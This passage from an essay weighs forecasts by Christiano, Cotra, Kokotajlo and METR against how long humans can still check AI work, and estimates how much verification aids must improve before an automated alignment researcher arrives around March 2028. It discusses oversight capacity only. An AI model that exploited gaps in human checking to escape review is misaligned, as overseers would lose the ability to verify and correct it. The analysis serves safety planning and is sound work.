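In a November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano predicted that better graders will help for the next few generations of models. This is one of the few forecasts that concern checking directly. In his lectures the same month, he called the available fixes "promising but partial".

How long that is depends on the length of a generation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each counts as a generation, the next few generations could pass within half a year. At one generation a year, they would last until about the end of the decade. Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, so he may well mean the shorter period.

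Other forecasts are about AI progress or its dangers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI improving AI faster and faster. The magazine adds that most people who worry about such extreme risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months. None of these forecasts dates the end of the checkable period. That period could end before an intelligence explosion or, if the aids improve fast enough, continue into one.

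Forecasts of task length have been hard to get right even a few months ahead. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she considered this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. In the conversion above, a factor-of-two error in task length shifts the result by only 3.6 months, while an error in the growth rate matters much more.

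By March 2028, about 15 months from now, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance alignment. At METR's rate, AI's task length will have grown 18-fold by then. If people were already at the limit of what they could check alone, an aid that never improved would need an m of 18 to last until that date. If the checkable length doubled every 7.2 months, a starting m of a little over four would be enough. In either case, the checkable period would have to extend past March 2028, because people would still need time to find out whether the new researcher was competent and trustworthy enough to take over.
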